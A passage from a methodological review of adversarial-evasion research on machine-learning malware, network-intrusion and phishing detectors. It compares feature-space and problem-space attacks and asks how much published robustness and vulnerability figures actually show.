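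| Relation between the sets | Resistance to the real attacker after an exhaustive search | After an incomplete search |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ contains $R$ | 80% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| $T$ lies inside $R$ | 0% to 80% | 0% to 80% |
| $T$ equals $R$ | exactly 80% | 0% to 80% |
| $T$ and $R$ merely overlap | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Experimenters can recover part of a bound by checking each sample separately. Suppose they use 100 samples. If the set of inputs tested, $T$, contains every input an attacker can produce, $R$, and someone proves that no input in $T$ evades detection for 70 of the samples, resistance is at least 70%, even if another 10 samples are undecided. If $T$ and $R$ only overlap, but someone builds working versions of 12 of the evasive inputs found for the other 20 samples, resistance is at most 88%.

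These percentages cover only the samples the detector caught before any alteration, so a detector that misses much ordinary malware can still score well.

Many feature-space experiments belong in the last row of the table. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks to phishing and network-traffic classifiers. It limits the size of each change but doesn't check whether the resulting feature values are consistent with one another. Some of the altered traffic records may be impossible for any flow to generate, in which case $T$ extends beyond $R$. An attacker who can make larger changes can also produce inputs outside $T$.

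### Why checking helps one claim more than the other

Checking that every altered input works and that an attacker could make it removes from $T$ any input outside $R$. This is exactly what a vulnerability claim requires, but it supports a robustness claim much less, because it doesn't add the inputs in $R$ that were missing from $T$. Each transformation the experimenter omits leaves more of $R$ untested.

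In the toy example, an exhaustive search over added links correctly shows that an attacker who can only add links cannot evade the detector. But if the attacker can also remove one of the 8 outside links without spoiling the page, a page with 7 outside links and 19 links in total scores about −0.4 and evades detection. The conclusion fails for this slightly more capable attacker because the search omitted one edit.

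Like the definition of $M$, a preservation test can be too broad and include broken objects in $T$, or too narrow and exclude working ones. An experimenter who wants to support both claims may therefore need a strict test for counting evasions and a lenient one for deciding that a sample resisted.

### Replacing a search with a proof

Exhaustive searches are possible for some classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained detectors on recorded network flows and tested how far an attacker could lower their scores by changing 42 features that depend at least partly on the attacker's own traffic. In the main comparison, each feature could change by up to 0.2 on a standardised logarithmic scale, so a typical feature could at most roughly double.

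Two of the detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. Their scores change only when a feature crosses one of a finite number of thresholds, so a solver can determine whether any permitted combination of changes evades detection. Zaro proved that between 99.8% and 99.9% of the tested flows resisted every permitted change to the random forest's inputs. For XGBoost, both bounds round to 100.0%. With a limit of 0.5, roughly a fivefold change, the ranges were 98.8% to 99.3% for the random forest and 99.3% to 99.7% for XGBoost. These are ranges because the solver left 49 cases undecided across all the runs.

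These are valid lower bounds for the inputs that Zaro permitted, but not for a real attacker, because $T$ and $R$ overlap only partly. An attacker might make larger changes. Changing the attack might also change the victim's replies, but Zaro held fixed the features that reflect those replies, such as the size of returning packets. Many of the permitted records are impossible. In the approximate attacks that Zaro ran alongside the exact search, between 74% and 93% of altered flows broke arithmetic relations such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration.

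Zaro had no exact search for the neural networks, so it used approximate attacks. With a limit of 0.5, one network still detected 75.8% of flows under an attack designed on a different model, but only 18.7%, on a smaller sample of flows, under an attack that queried the network directly. Testing only the weaker attack would have given a detection rate about four times as high. Zaro therefore describes the lowest rate from the approximate attacks as a worst case over the attacks tried, not as a certified bound.

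A designer can also build the bound into the detector. In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature can never lower the maliciousness score, so an attacker cannot make a detected sample evade the classifier just by adding features. Establishing this requires no search over possible attacks. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be broken down into a monotonic detector working on derived features.

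The guarantee reduces accuracy. Pierazzi and colleagues report that monotonic classifiers for Windows malware raised many false alarms and lost 13% of detections on average. They also ask whether an attacker could start from a harmless program and add a minimal malicious part. The program's score would rise, but perhaps not enough to trigger an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to additions to malware that the classifier already detects.

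### The Android study

Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated their framework on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They attacked two classifiers, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, with full knowledge of both. DREBIN adds up weights for components present in an app, such as permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM, a variant of DREBIN, spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

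Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 unaltered and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. Sec-SVM's extra resistance to feature changes therefore came with a considerable loss of ordinary detection. Pierazzi and colleagues altered only the detected apps. They added material from harmless apps and argued that this preserved the malicious behaviour by design, because the added code would never run. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator in what they called a smoke test, a quick check for fundamental damage.

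Pierazzi and colleagues report a 100% success rate because every app that their software managed to alter evaded the classifier. The rate excludes apps that the software failed to alter. The software completed 85% to 89.5% of alterations against DREBIN and 73.3% to 80.4% against Sec-SVM, depending on how far below the threshold they pushed the score. Excluding the failures is reasonable if they come from ordinary bugs, as the paper says, but a reader who wants a bound should count those apps as undecided. On that count, at least 80.4% of detected apps were vulnerable to the easier attack on Sec-SVM, provided that the altered apps worked.

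Scano and colleagues tested that proviso on 100 detected apps. The original code built only 4 altered apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to an incompatibility between two of the code's components. After they repaired this, the code built every altered app, and all of them evaded the classifier and installed, but none of the 50 they examined more closely ran without a fatal error. After a second repair, all 50 ran. Of these, 32 according to their table, or 38 according to their text, also reproduced the original app's recorded behaviour.

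An experimenter who checked only whether these apps installed would have accepted all of them after the first repair. The retest shows that preservation by construction is an argument about a design, and that faults in the software can defeat it. It does not show how many of the original study's apps worked, because it used a phone with Android 11, which was released after the original experiments.

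Better evidence now supports the vulnerability claim itself. Scano and colleagues built a different problem-space attack that evaded both classifiers on every app, and 46 of the 50 apps they examined passed the full behavioural test. They attribute two of the four failures to apps that broke even when repackaged unchanged, and the other two to apps whose behaviour their monitoring tool could not fully record.

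### Do feature-space tests overestimate evasion?

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, credit Pierazzi and colleagues with explaining why feature-space success rates "systematically overestimate realisable ones". Pierazzi and colleagues' theorems show only that the feature-space rate is equal to or higher than the realisable rate when the feature-space rules permit every change a real attack could cause and the search is complete. If the rules are too narrow or the search is incomplete, the feature-space rate may be lower.

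Measuring robustness in feature space can also lead researchers to underestimate an attacker, as the Android study found. Sec-SVM's designers had measured its strength by the number of features an attacker must change. Pierazzi and colleagues found that evading it did take more feature changes, but that the altered apps were similar in size and other statistics to those that evaded DREBIN. They concluded that the feature-space measure had overestimated the defence.

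The best support for the claim comes from a 2025 competition on Android malware detection. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports how five detectors performed under both kinds of attack when each attack could modify at most 100 features. The paper's own detector, also called DeepTrust, was not an official entrant in the problem-space track.

| Detector | Malware detected, feature-space attack | Malware detected, problem-space attack |
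|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 0.0% | 3.8% |

All five detectors caught more malware under the problem-space attack than under the feature-space attack, as the claim predicts. But only the feature-space attacker knew the list of features, so some of the difference may come from that knowledge rather than from the difficulty of building working apps. The difference ranges from under 3 percentage points for SVM-CB to 58 for DeepTrust. The problem-space attack hardly lowered DeepTrust's detection rate, which was 78.3% on unaltered malware. DeepTrust may be hard to evade with real apps, or this attack may have been poorly suited to it.

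When Scano and colleagues gave both attackers full knowledge, a feature-space attack and their own problem-space attack no longer differed in evasion. Both evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM every time, and they needed the same average number of feature changes, 1.0 against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. If the four apps that failed the behavioural test were counted as failed attacks, the problem-space rate would be about 92%, still close to the feature-space rate.

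Zaro's results are also hard to reconcile with a systematic overestimate of attack strength. Zaro repeated the approximate attacks with the altered flows forced to obey the arithmetic relations that most of them had broken. Under the direct-query attack with a limit of 0.5, this correction changed the random forest's detection rate from 99.8% to 99.7%, the weakest neural network's from 18.7% to 20.7%, and another neural network's from 66.7% to 65.6%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The corrected flows may still not correspond to real traffic, so this is evidence only that removing the most obvious impossibilities need not weaken an attack.

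Problem-space success rates can also be too high. Scano and colleagues retested another published attack on Android apps, AdvDroidZero, and found that only 28 of 50 altered apps passed their behavioural test. They estimate that the attack's success rate against DREBIN on one dataset falls from 84% to about 48% when broken apps are excluded. The estimate is approximate because it applies an average failure rate to all the detectors. Even so, the correction is larger than the difference between the feature-space and problem-space results for four of the five detectors in the competition.

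The difference between a feature-space evasion rate and a realistic one depends on which impossible inputs the test included, which possible ones it left out, and how thoroughly the experimenter searched. A reader therefore cannot convert the first rate into the second by subtracting a standard amount.

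## Checking whether altered network records correspond to real traffic

Wagner and Soto disguised a list of system calls, and in 2006 Fogla, Sharif and colleagues applied the same idea to the contents of network packets in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*. Their target was PAYL, an anomaly detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length and scores a new packet by how far its byte frequencies depart from that profile. Attackers already had tools that rewrote an attack's bytes every time they sent it, which defeats a detector that looks for a fixed signature. But the rewritten attacks still looked nothing like web traffic, and PAYL could catch all of them. Fogla and colleagues instead re-encoded an attack so that its byte frequencies matched those of normal packets, and classed the result as a kind of mimicry attack.

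They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their own department, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker a fifteenth day to learn from. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets to estimate the profile. Even with an alarm threshold low enough to flag one normal packet in ten, PAYL missed an attack spread over five packets of 730 bytes. A version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes did only slightly better. It scored the disguised packets higher, but it also scored normal packets higher, so the threshold had to rise.

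To preserve the attack's functionality, the attacker must leave some bytes unchanged, including those that trigger the vulnerability, and choose the remaining bytes to compensate for them. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a one-to-one encoding that uses only familiar byte pairs is NP-complete, so no known fast method works in every case. This is weak evidence of robustness because PAYL tolerates some unfamiliar pairs, and a quick approximate method was good enough to evade it.

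The altered attack should still work, because the encoding is reversible and the code that reverses it is sent with the attack. But the published results are anomaly scores, and Fogla and colleagues report no test in which the altered packets compromised a server. Wagner and Soto also report no test of whether their altered attack worked.

### One flow record and four grades of evidence

Many later detectors classify flow records, which summarise a connection in a few dozen numbers. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes and lasts 2 seconds. Its mean packet size must be 500 bytes, its rate must be 2,500 bytes per second, and the 9 gaps between its packets must average about 0.22 seconds. If an experimenter changes only the mean packet size, to 400, no real flow could produce the record. An attacker who wants a mean of 400 could send 4,000 bytes in the same 10 packets. Keeping all 5,000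 bytes would take 12.5 packets, so the closest the attacker can get is 12 packets with a mean of 417 or 13 with a mean of 385.

A record can satisfy all this arithmetic and still describe a harmless flow. Suppose the original flow was one of thousands in a flood, an attack that sends a server more traffic than it can handle. The experimenter stretches every flow from 2 seconds to 200 and corrects the rates and gaps to match. Any computer could send the new flows, but the traffic now arrives at a hundredth of the original rate. The server may be able to handle that, so a detector that labels these records harmless may be correct.

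Experiments on network detectors therefore offer four grades of evidence:

| Grade | What the experimenter has | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained edits | Feature values that the detector misclassifies | Whether any traffic has those values |
| Edits under feature rules | Misclassified values that obey a list of rules | Relations the rules omit, whether the attacker can send such traffic, and whether it does harm |
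| Valid packets | Packets that still evade when software recomputes their features | Whether the packets do harm |
| Replay with harm confirmed | Traffic that evades the detector and has an observed malicious effect | Whether the result holds on other networks |

To confirm that an altered attack still does harm, an experimenter usually has to run it again. Resending recorded packets is often not enough, because the server uses new identifying numbers for each connection and the old packets don't match them. The experimenter then has to check for the attack's effect, such as whether the server slowed down, a scan listed the right open ports, or a stolen file arrived intact.

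### Unconstrained edits in 2026

Several papers from 2026 still test detectors with unconstrained edits. One is *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, in which a random forest lost 73 points of accuracy. Its classifiers used 30 features, including the flow ID, ports, protocol and timestamp. A flow ID is text that identifies one connection. The paper converts it to an arbitrary number, and the attack shifts that number slightly along with the other features, so it then identifies a different connection or none.

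The paper concedes that not every altered record corresponds to a real flow, but argues that the changes are small enough that an attacker could plausibly make them. This argument is reasonable for packet timing and sizes, but makes no sense for an arbitrary code. Identifiers may also explain part of the random forest's large drop in performance. If all the attacks in a dataset happened at certain times, a classifier can do very well on unaltered data by learning those times, and a small shift in the timestamp may then change its decisions. The paper did not test this explanation.

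*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* has a similar problem with UNSW-NB15, a common collection of recorded traffic. The paper represents each connection's protocol, service and state as whole numbers, then lets the attack change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If two protocols have the codes 6 and 7, a value of 6.4 doesn't correspond to any protocol. The paper says that breaking the relations between features gives records that "no real flow could generate", and leaves fixing this to future work.

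Its most useful result is that measured robustness can depend heavily on how the attack searches for edits. On a dataset of encrypted traffic, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 99.7% across the permitted edit sizes under one query-based attack and 43.8% under another. The weaker attack makes tiny changes to the input and uses the resulting changes in the score to choose a direction. XGBoost's score changes only at thresholds, so the tiny changes gave the attack no direction to follow. A designer who had run only that attack might have claimed near-perfect robustness, and rules about valid traffic would not have exposed the mistake.

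In unconstrained tests, a detector's general instability can also look like skilful evasion. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, checked for this by comparing each optimised edit with random noise of the same maximum size. They tested XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, which classify a new record using labelled examples supplied with it. On CIC-IDS2017, a collection of labelled attack traffic, the optimised attack at the largest size fooled one of the foundation models, TabICL, only 0.6 percentage points more often than random noise did. On N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from household devices, the optimised attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's decisions at that size, and noise changed 26.1%.

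Nassiri and colleagues treat these results as "model-space vulnerability" and do not claim that the altered records correspond to real traffic. Their measure also counts every changed decision, so unless all the attacked records were malicious, some of the "evasions" are harmless flows that the classifier began to flag.

### Rules written by hand

Researchers had recognised the problem by 2019, when Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea first described *FENCE*, an early attempt to build relations between features into the attack. When the search changes one feature, the method also updates the features that depend on it. Chernikova and Oprea applied it to detectors of malicious domains and of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and also used it for hardening. An attacker could evade the botnet detector by making as few as 12 additional connections. Adding connections is a sensible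 change to permit because the original malicious ones can continue unchanged, but it is still an inference that the attack works as well as before.

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) that many experiments assumed attackers with complete knowledge of the detector or free access to it, which few intruders have. Their model describes an attacker's power in five areas: the training data, the features, the detection model, the detector's answers, and the depth at which the attacker can alter an input. An attacker who can edit feature values inside the detector has already broken into the defender's system, whereas a more ordinary intruder can only change the traffic and must accept whatever features result.

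An experiment can restrict how an attacker alters traffic features, what the attacker knows about the detector, or both. Zolbayar (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, imposed both. The attack obeyed rules about realistic network behaviour and still evaded two neural-network detectors, with an average success rate of 99% when the attacker had full knowledge of them. The rate fell to 85% with less knowledge and 70% with the least.

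Many experiments continued to omit such rules. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) reviewed 17 earlier studies and judged that 6 had preserved the relations between features. Only 1 of the 7 studies that gave the attacker full knowledge had done so, compared with 5 of the other 10. They did not select the studies systematically, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. The paper's own attack illustrates Apruzzese and colleagues' concern. It is meant for an attacker with no access to the detector, yet the attacker infers the detector's reactions partly from its processor and memory use, which an outsider could not ordinarily measure.

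Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit recent rules, in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a successor to CIC-IDS2017, and each record had 76 features. The attacker could change five: the number of packets and the number of bytes in each direction, and the duration. Each had to stay within the range found in the data. Software then recalculated eight others, including the mean packet size and the bytes per second, and the remaining 63 stayed fixed.

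These rules would have rejected the first bad edit to the example flow, because they recalculate the mean packet size. They would have missed some other impossible records, because Zhang and colleagues do not recalculate the gaps between packets, which the dataset also describes. If the example flow grows from 2 seconds to 3 while the average gap stays at 0.22 seconds, the 9 gaps still add up to only about 2 seconds.

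The rules also give the attacker more control than attackers usually have. Two of the five editable features describe traffic that the victim sends back. An attacker can influence these replies but usually cannot freely set their number and size, which is why Zaro held such features fixed. The rules also allow the attacker to remove bytes that the attack needs, or to slow a flood until it has no effect. The altered records are more believable than unconstrained ones, but they may not represent working attacks.

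### Rules learned from faulty data

Writing rules by hand takes expert knowledge, so some researchers try to learn them from recorded traffic. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between each pair of features and grouped the closely correlated ones. They let the attack edit only the features outside these groups, 30 of the 77 in their version of CIC-IDS2017. They also removed flow IDs, addresses, ports and timestamps before training.

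Two features can be weakly correlated even when one limits the other. Kumar and colleagues give the smallest forward packet as an example of a feature that the attack may edit, because it is only weakly correlated with statistics such as the mean packet size. But the smallest packet can never be larger than the mean. If every forward packet in the example flow were 500 bytes, the attack could not raise the smallest to 600 without also raising the mean. Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, so it can easily miss such a limit.

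After choosing the features, Kumar and colleagues generate the altered record with a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. They describe adding noise to a record until it is effectively random, then rebuilding a record from the noise while steering it towards a wrong classification. The results should look statistically like real traffic, but that resemblance is poor evidence of functionality preservation, because a record rebuilt from noise may not describe the same activity as the original attack.

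Learned rules also reproduce errors in the data. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen found errors in how the creators of CIC-IDS2017 had generated the traffic, divided it into flows, computed the features and assigned the labels. The researchers had to reconstruct or relabel more than 20% of the original traffic. For example, the software that computes the features ended a flow at the first packet announcing the end of a connection, so the connection's last few packets became a separate flow.

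This fault makes learned rules too permissive. The leftover packets appear in the data as tiny flows, so a program that learns rules from the data will accept similar flows as ordinary connections. An altered record could then pass as realistic because it resembles these faulty flows.

The original dataset gave the same labels to successful attacks and to "attempted" ones, which are flows that came from an attack but showed no malicious activity. Engelen and colleagues separated the two when they corrected the dataset. An experimenter who uses the original data and keeps altered records close to the recorded attacks may therefore be keeping them close to flows that did no harm. If a detector classifies such an altered record as harmless, the experiment counts an evasion even though there was no working attack.

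Other faults make classification too easy. Nassiri and colleagues found seven features in CIC-IDS2017 that could each separate attacks from normal traffic with more than 97% accuracy using a single threshold. Four of the seven describe packets travelling back from the victim. The researchers removed all seven as possible shortcuts. A detector that relies on such a feature may be reacting to how the dataset's creators set up the test network, and a rule learned from the same data may describe that setup rather than network traffic in general. The researchers also removed exact duplicates from N-BaIoT, which made up about 41% of its records. Duplicates can put the same record in both the training and the test data, and they give repeated traffic extra weight in any correlation.

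Cleaning the data can cause a different problem. A flow whose packets all arrive at practically the same instant has a duration of zero, so dividing its bytes by its duration gives an infinite rate. Nassiri and colleagues delete records with infinite values, as does *Categorical Robustness Assessment*. This makes training easier, but an attacker can still send extremely short flows, and the experiment no longer tests how the detector handles them.

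### From records to packets

An experimenter can avoid many of these errors by altering packets and then computing the features from them, so that the mean packet size, for example, comes from real packet sizes. *Deep PackGen* (2023) altered packets with the aim of evading detectors that classify packets directly, while "maintaining functionality for communication". That is a weaker requirement than preserving the attack's function, since a packet can reach its destination and be readable there without doing what the attacker intended.

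PANTS, a framework by Minhao Jin and Maria Apostolaki, builds the constraints into the search. It combines the optimisation methods used on images with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The conditions describe what the attacker can do to packets and what any valid flow must satisfy, so the search produces a sequence of packets instead of just a list of features. This handles the relations that Zhang and colleagues had to restore by hand. The results depend on how accurate and complete the conditions are. If delaying a packet would ruin the attack and no condition forbids the delay, the solver may delay it.

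Even a method designed to produce packets can fail at the last step. PANDA, an attack that Swain and colleagues published in 2024, represents 235 packets as an image, with a row for each packet and a column for each of 235 bits. The bits encode the packet's length, its addresses and ports, and the time since the previous packet. Software can convert the image back into packets, so PANDA can use attacks developed for images. It alters only the timing bits, which leaves the packets' contents unchanged.

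In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used PANDA on traffic from devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The traffic included port scans, which are a good test for timing changes because a scan that runs at a different pace can still find open ports. While held in memory, the altered pictures of the traffic clearly changed the detector's scores. When the researchers saved the pictures as packets and read the packets back in, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values.

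They attribute this to the packet file's requirements that each time be a whole number of microseconds and that no packet arrive before the one it follows. The attack's changes to the bits may also contribute. Each bit starts as 0 or 1, and at the setting they used, the attack moves a bit by one half. A packet cannot store the resulting fraction, so much of the apparent evasion may have depended on values that were lost when the picture was converted to traffic.

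The same finding weakens the paper's main claim about defence. Bunzel and Siwakoti propose two detectors for PANDA's alterations. One caught 99.7% of the altered samples, but it worked on the pictures in memory, which no attacker can send. The other caught 98.6% of samples that had been through a packet file. By then most of the alterations' effect had been lost, so the original detector would probably have flagged many of these samples anyway. Neither figure is good evidence that the defence catches altered traffic that evades the original detector. The tests also did not include adaptive attacks, because the attacker knew nothing about the new detectors.

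Nassiri and colleagues describe PLAA, another packet-level method from 2026, as designed to preserve both valid flows and the malicious purpose of the traffic, but this still needs to be tested. According to Ennaji and colleagues, a 2024 study injected altered packets back into network traffic but did not adequately explain how it kept the traffic functional. Sending the packets shows that they can exist, but the highest grade of evidence also requires someone to observe the harm.

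### Whether rules reduced evasion or redirected the search

In the recent experiments, researchers used different data and set different rules for altered records. In each, the researchers' own software applied the rules, and only Bunzel and Siwakoti converted altered records into packets and measured them again.

| Study | Data | Requirements beyond a limit on size | Result without them | Result with them |
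|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Categorical Robustness Assessment* | ACI-IoT-2023 | None | Random forest accuracy falls to about 27% | Not tested |
| *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT, HIKARI-2021 | None | XGBoost accuracy averages 30% to 46% under the strongest attack | Not tested |
| Nassiri and colleagues | CIC-IDS2017, N-BaIoT | Values stay within observed ranges | Not tested | Up to 54 points more changed decisions than random noise causes |
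| Zhang and colleagues | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Five editable features, eight recalculated | Standard attack does better by "over 50%" | About 40% of attacks missed, or 90% with a new attack |
| Kumar and colleagues | CIC-IDS2017, CICDDoS2019, UNSW-NB15 | Edits only to weakly correlated features | Not directly comparable | Success up to 29.93% higher than standard attacks |
| Bunzel and Siwakoti | UQ-IoT-IDS-2021 | Timing changes only, then conversion to packets | Altered pictures evade in memory | Scores return nearly to their original values |

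In the most direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard attack from image research with and without their rules. They report that the rules caused a performance loss of "over 50%", but do not say whether this means percentage points. With the rules, the detector missed about 40% of malicious flows at the largest edit sizes. Taken alone, these results could suggest that realistic constraints make the detector fairly hard to evade.

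They then changed the attack's goal. The standard attack pushes each record towards the "harmless" label. The new one looks for a single change that, applied to every record, dominates the classifier's output whatever the record originally contained. Both attacks followed the same rules, had the same limit on the size of the change, and could edit only the same five features, but under the new one the detector missed about 90% of malicious flows. The rules had made the standard attack less successful, and an attack better suited to them recovered most of that loss.

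The limit on the size of changes may be looser than it appears. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each feature by its range in the data and allowed changes of up to 4% of that range. If a few flows are enormous, 4% of the range may be many times the size of a typical flow. The 90% figure may therefore partly reflect changes that would be very conspicuous or resource-intensive on a real network, or that would stop the attack from working.

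Other evidence also suggests that feature rules alone give a defender little protection. Sheatsley and colleagues found that network constraints did not significantly improve robustness, according to Kumar and colleagues. When Zaro made altered flows satisfy the arithmetic relationships they had violated, detection rates barely changed. Neither result is surprising if the detector has several weaknesses, because when a rule blocks the use of one, the attacker can look for another.

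There is less evidence that the rules shift the attacker's search to different features. *FENCE* is consistent with this, since its attacker evades the botnet detector by adding connections. So is polymorphic blending, in which the attacker leaves the essential bytes alone and changes the rest. But neither isolates the effect of the rules. That would require running the same attack with and without them and recording which features it changed each time.

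Conversion to packets had a much larger effect in Bunzel and Siwakoti's experiment than arithmetic corrections had in Zaro's. However, the experiment covers only one attack on one family of detectors, and PANDA's search did not account for the rounding that undid its changes. A search limited to whole microseconds might find timings that still work after conversion, but Bunzel and Siwakoti did not try one.

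## Checking whether an altered phishing page still deceives, and at what cost

An experimenter can test whether altered network traffic still does harm by sending it to a test server. An altered phishing page is harder to check. Software can verify that the page loads in a browser and collects what the visitor types, but the page also has to persuade the visitor to type a password, and whether it does depends partly on the visitor.

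Phishing pages also vary in how well they deceive. A page may fool half the people who see it, and an edit that reduces this to a quarter only partly preserves the page's function. Wagner and Soto could instead sort traces into those that achieve the attacker's goal and those that do not. Pierazzi and colleagues list plausibility as a separate constraint, which malware authors can often ignore, but a phishing page works partly by being plausible.

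In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe phishing defence as two steps. The detector blocks the page or lets it through, and then the visitor decides whether to believe it. If the visitor recognises the page as phishing, the detector's mistake does little damage. They reviewed 17 earlier user studies of phishing websites and found none that used pages known to have evaded a deployed machine-learning detector. Researchers who attacked detectors usually stopped once the detector had failed.

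### Where the attacker makes the change

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, distinguish three stages at which an attacker can interfere with a phishing detector:

- Website: the attacker edits the page or its address before the detector receives it. Any phisher can do this.
- Preprocessing: an attacker with access to the detector changes the features as the software computes them. For example, the software might record a 40-character address as having 20 characters. The values must still be consistent with one another, because the detector checks for corrupted data.
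- Model input: the attacker changes the features after those checks, so even an address length of zero is possible.

Editing the website is a problem-space attack. The preprocessing stage resembles a constrained feature-space attack, and the model-input stage an unconstrained one.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this scheme restores the value of older feature-space experiments, because an attacker who has broken into the detector can enter any values, whether or not a real page could produce them. This is correct, but it makes those experiments relevant only to a much more powerful attacker. Someone with that much access might overwrite the detector's verdict instead, but the paper sets this possibility aside because it does not involve the classifier. The paper also considers such break-ins unlikely in ordinary phishing, which is cheap and usually fails.

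The experiment covered 18 detectors, one for each combination of two web page collections, three kinds of classifier and three feature sets. The classifiers were logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), a random forest and a convolutional neural network. The feature sets were 35 features related to the page's address, 22 computed from the page's code, and all 57 together.

Apruzzese and colleagues tested 12 attacks on each detector, grouped into four families. In two families, the attacker edited the website, either with a rough idea of what such detectors examine or with knowledge of how the software computes the features. The third family acted at the preprocessing stage and the fourth at the model input. Each family had three versions, aimed at the address, the page's code, or both. None of the attackers could query the detector or see its verdict. Every attack started from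 the same 100 detected pages, and the researchers repeated the procedure 50 times with different training data.

The easiest website edits weakened some detectors much more than others. On the δPhish dataset, editing both the address and the code reduced logistic regression's detection rate from 86% to 36%, while the neural network and random forest fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the Zenodo dataset, logistic regression failed again but the other two hardly changed. The neural network's small drop was statistically significant ($p = 0.002$) and the random forest's was not ($p = 0.22$). The paper concludes that the random forest was unaffected, but the test only failed to find an effect. With 50 repetitions, any average effect was probably small.

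Some guessed edits made the phishing pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only address features detected 56% of the original δPhish pages but about 84% of the edited ones.

Changes at the model input were usually the most damaging and defeated most of the detectors that used all 57 features. Preprocessing changes tended to do more damage than website edits by the better-informed attacker, with exceptions such as the neural network on Zenodo, which withstood the preprocessing changes better than it did the edited pages. The researchers had tried to predict which features an edited page would have, but the real pages' features differed from the predictions. These differences are the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues described, and they made the real attack stronger against some detectors and weaker against others.

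The attacks that lowered detection the most generally also took the most effort. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the easiest website edits take about a dozen lines of simple code, while changes at the model input require breaking deep into the detector. They argue that small drops in detection still matter, because phishers create thousands of pages a day and can automate easy edits.

A defender can also remove the features that an attacker is likely to target. Detectors that ignored the address were unaffected by changes to it. But removing features can also reduce detection of unaltered phishing pages. On unaltered δPhish pages, the random forest detected 97% of phishing with all the features, 94% with only the page's code and 45% with only the address.

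Apruzzese and colleagues designed the website edits so that visitors would not notice them and the page would keep working. To support this, they explained what the edits do, but they did not test the edits on visitors.

### Stronger searches and newer detectors

The website attackers in *SpacePhish* could not learn from failed attempts. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) let the attacker see the detector's confidence score and introduced 14 kinds of edit to the page's code, all designed to preserve its function and appearance. With 30 queries, their attack completely evaded the *SpacePhish* detectors they tested.

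The earlier detection rates were therefore valid only for an attacker who edits blindly. The claim that edits preserve a page's function by design still rests on reasoning about the edits rather than on a test of the edited page, as it did for the Android apps that Scano and colleagues retested. However, browsers display an edited page immediately, so a broken page is easier to notice than a broken app.

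*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (Song, Casas and Meo, 2026) tests a newer detector, SpecularNet, on the *SpacePhish* edits. SpecularNet examines the domain name and the arrangement of elements in the page's code, but ignores the text. It records whether an element has a link, but not where the link leads.

| Test | Accuracy on Zenodo | Accuracy on δPhish |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.90% | 90.82% |
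| Simple attack | 94.90% | 83.67% |
| Advanced attack | 94.39% | 73.47% |

Song and colleagues call SpecularNet robust overall and contrast its results with a loss of up to 50% in *SpacePhish*. That comparison makes SpecularNet look better than it should, because the 50-point loss was for logistic regression, the weakest classifier. The random forest and the neural network lost about 15 points on δPhish under the easiest attack that altered both the address and the code. SpecularNet lost 7 points under the simple attack and 17 under the advanced one.

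The test also used attacks designed for other detectors. The *SpacePhish* code edits aimed to change the balance between internal and external links, which is not part of SpecularNet's input. The edits could affect SpecularNet only incidentally, for example by adding elements to the page, but on δPhish even this reduced accuracy considerably. An adaptive attack would target the arrangement of elements directly. Song and colleagues exclude an attacker who has full knowledge and can redesign the code freely without spoiling the page. They argue that such changes are difficult to make without visible damage, but they report no test of this with people.

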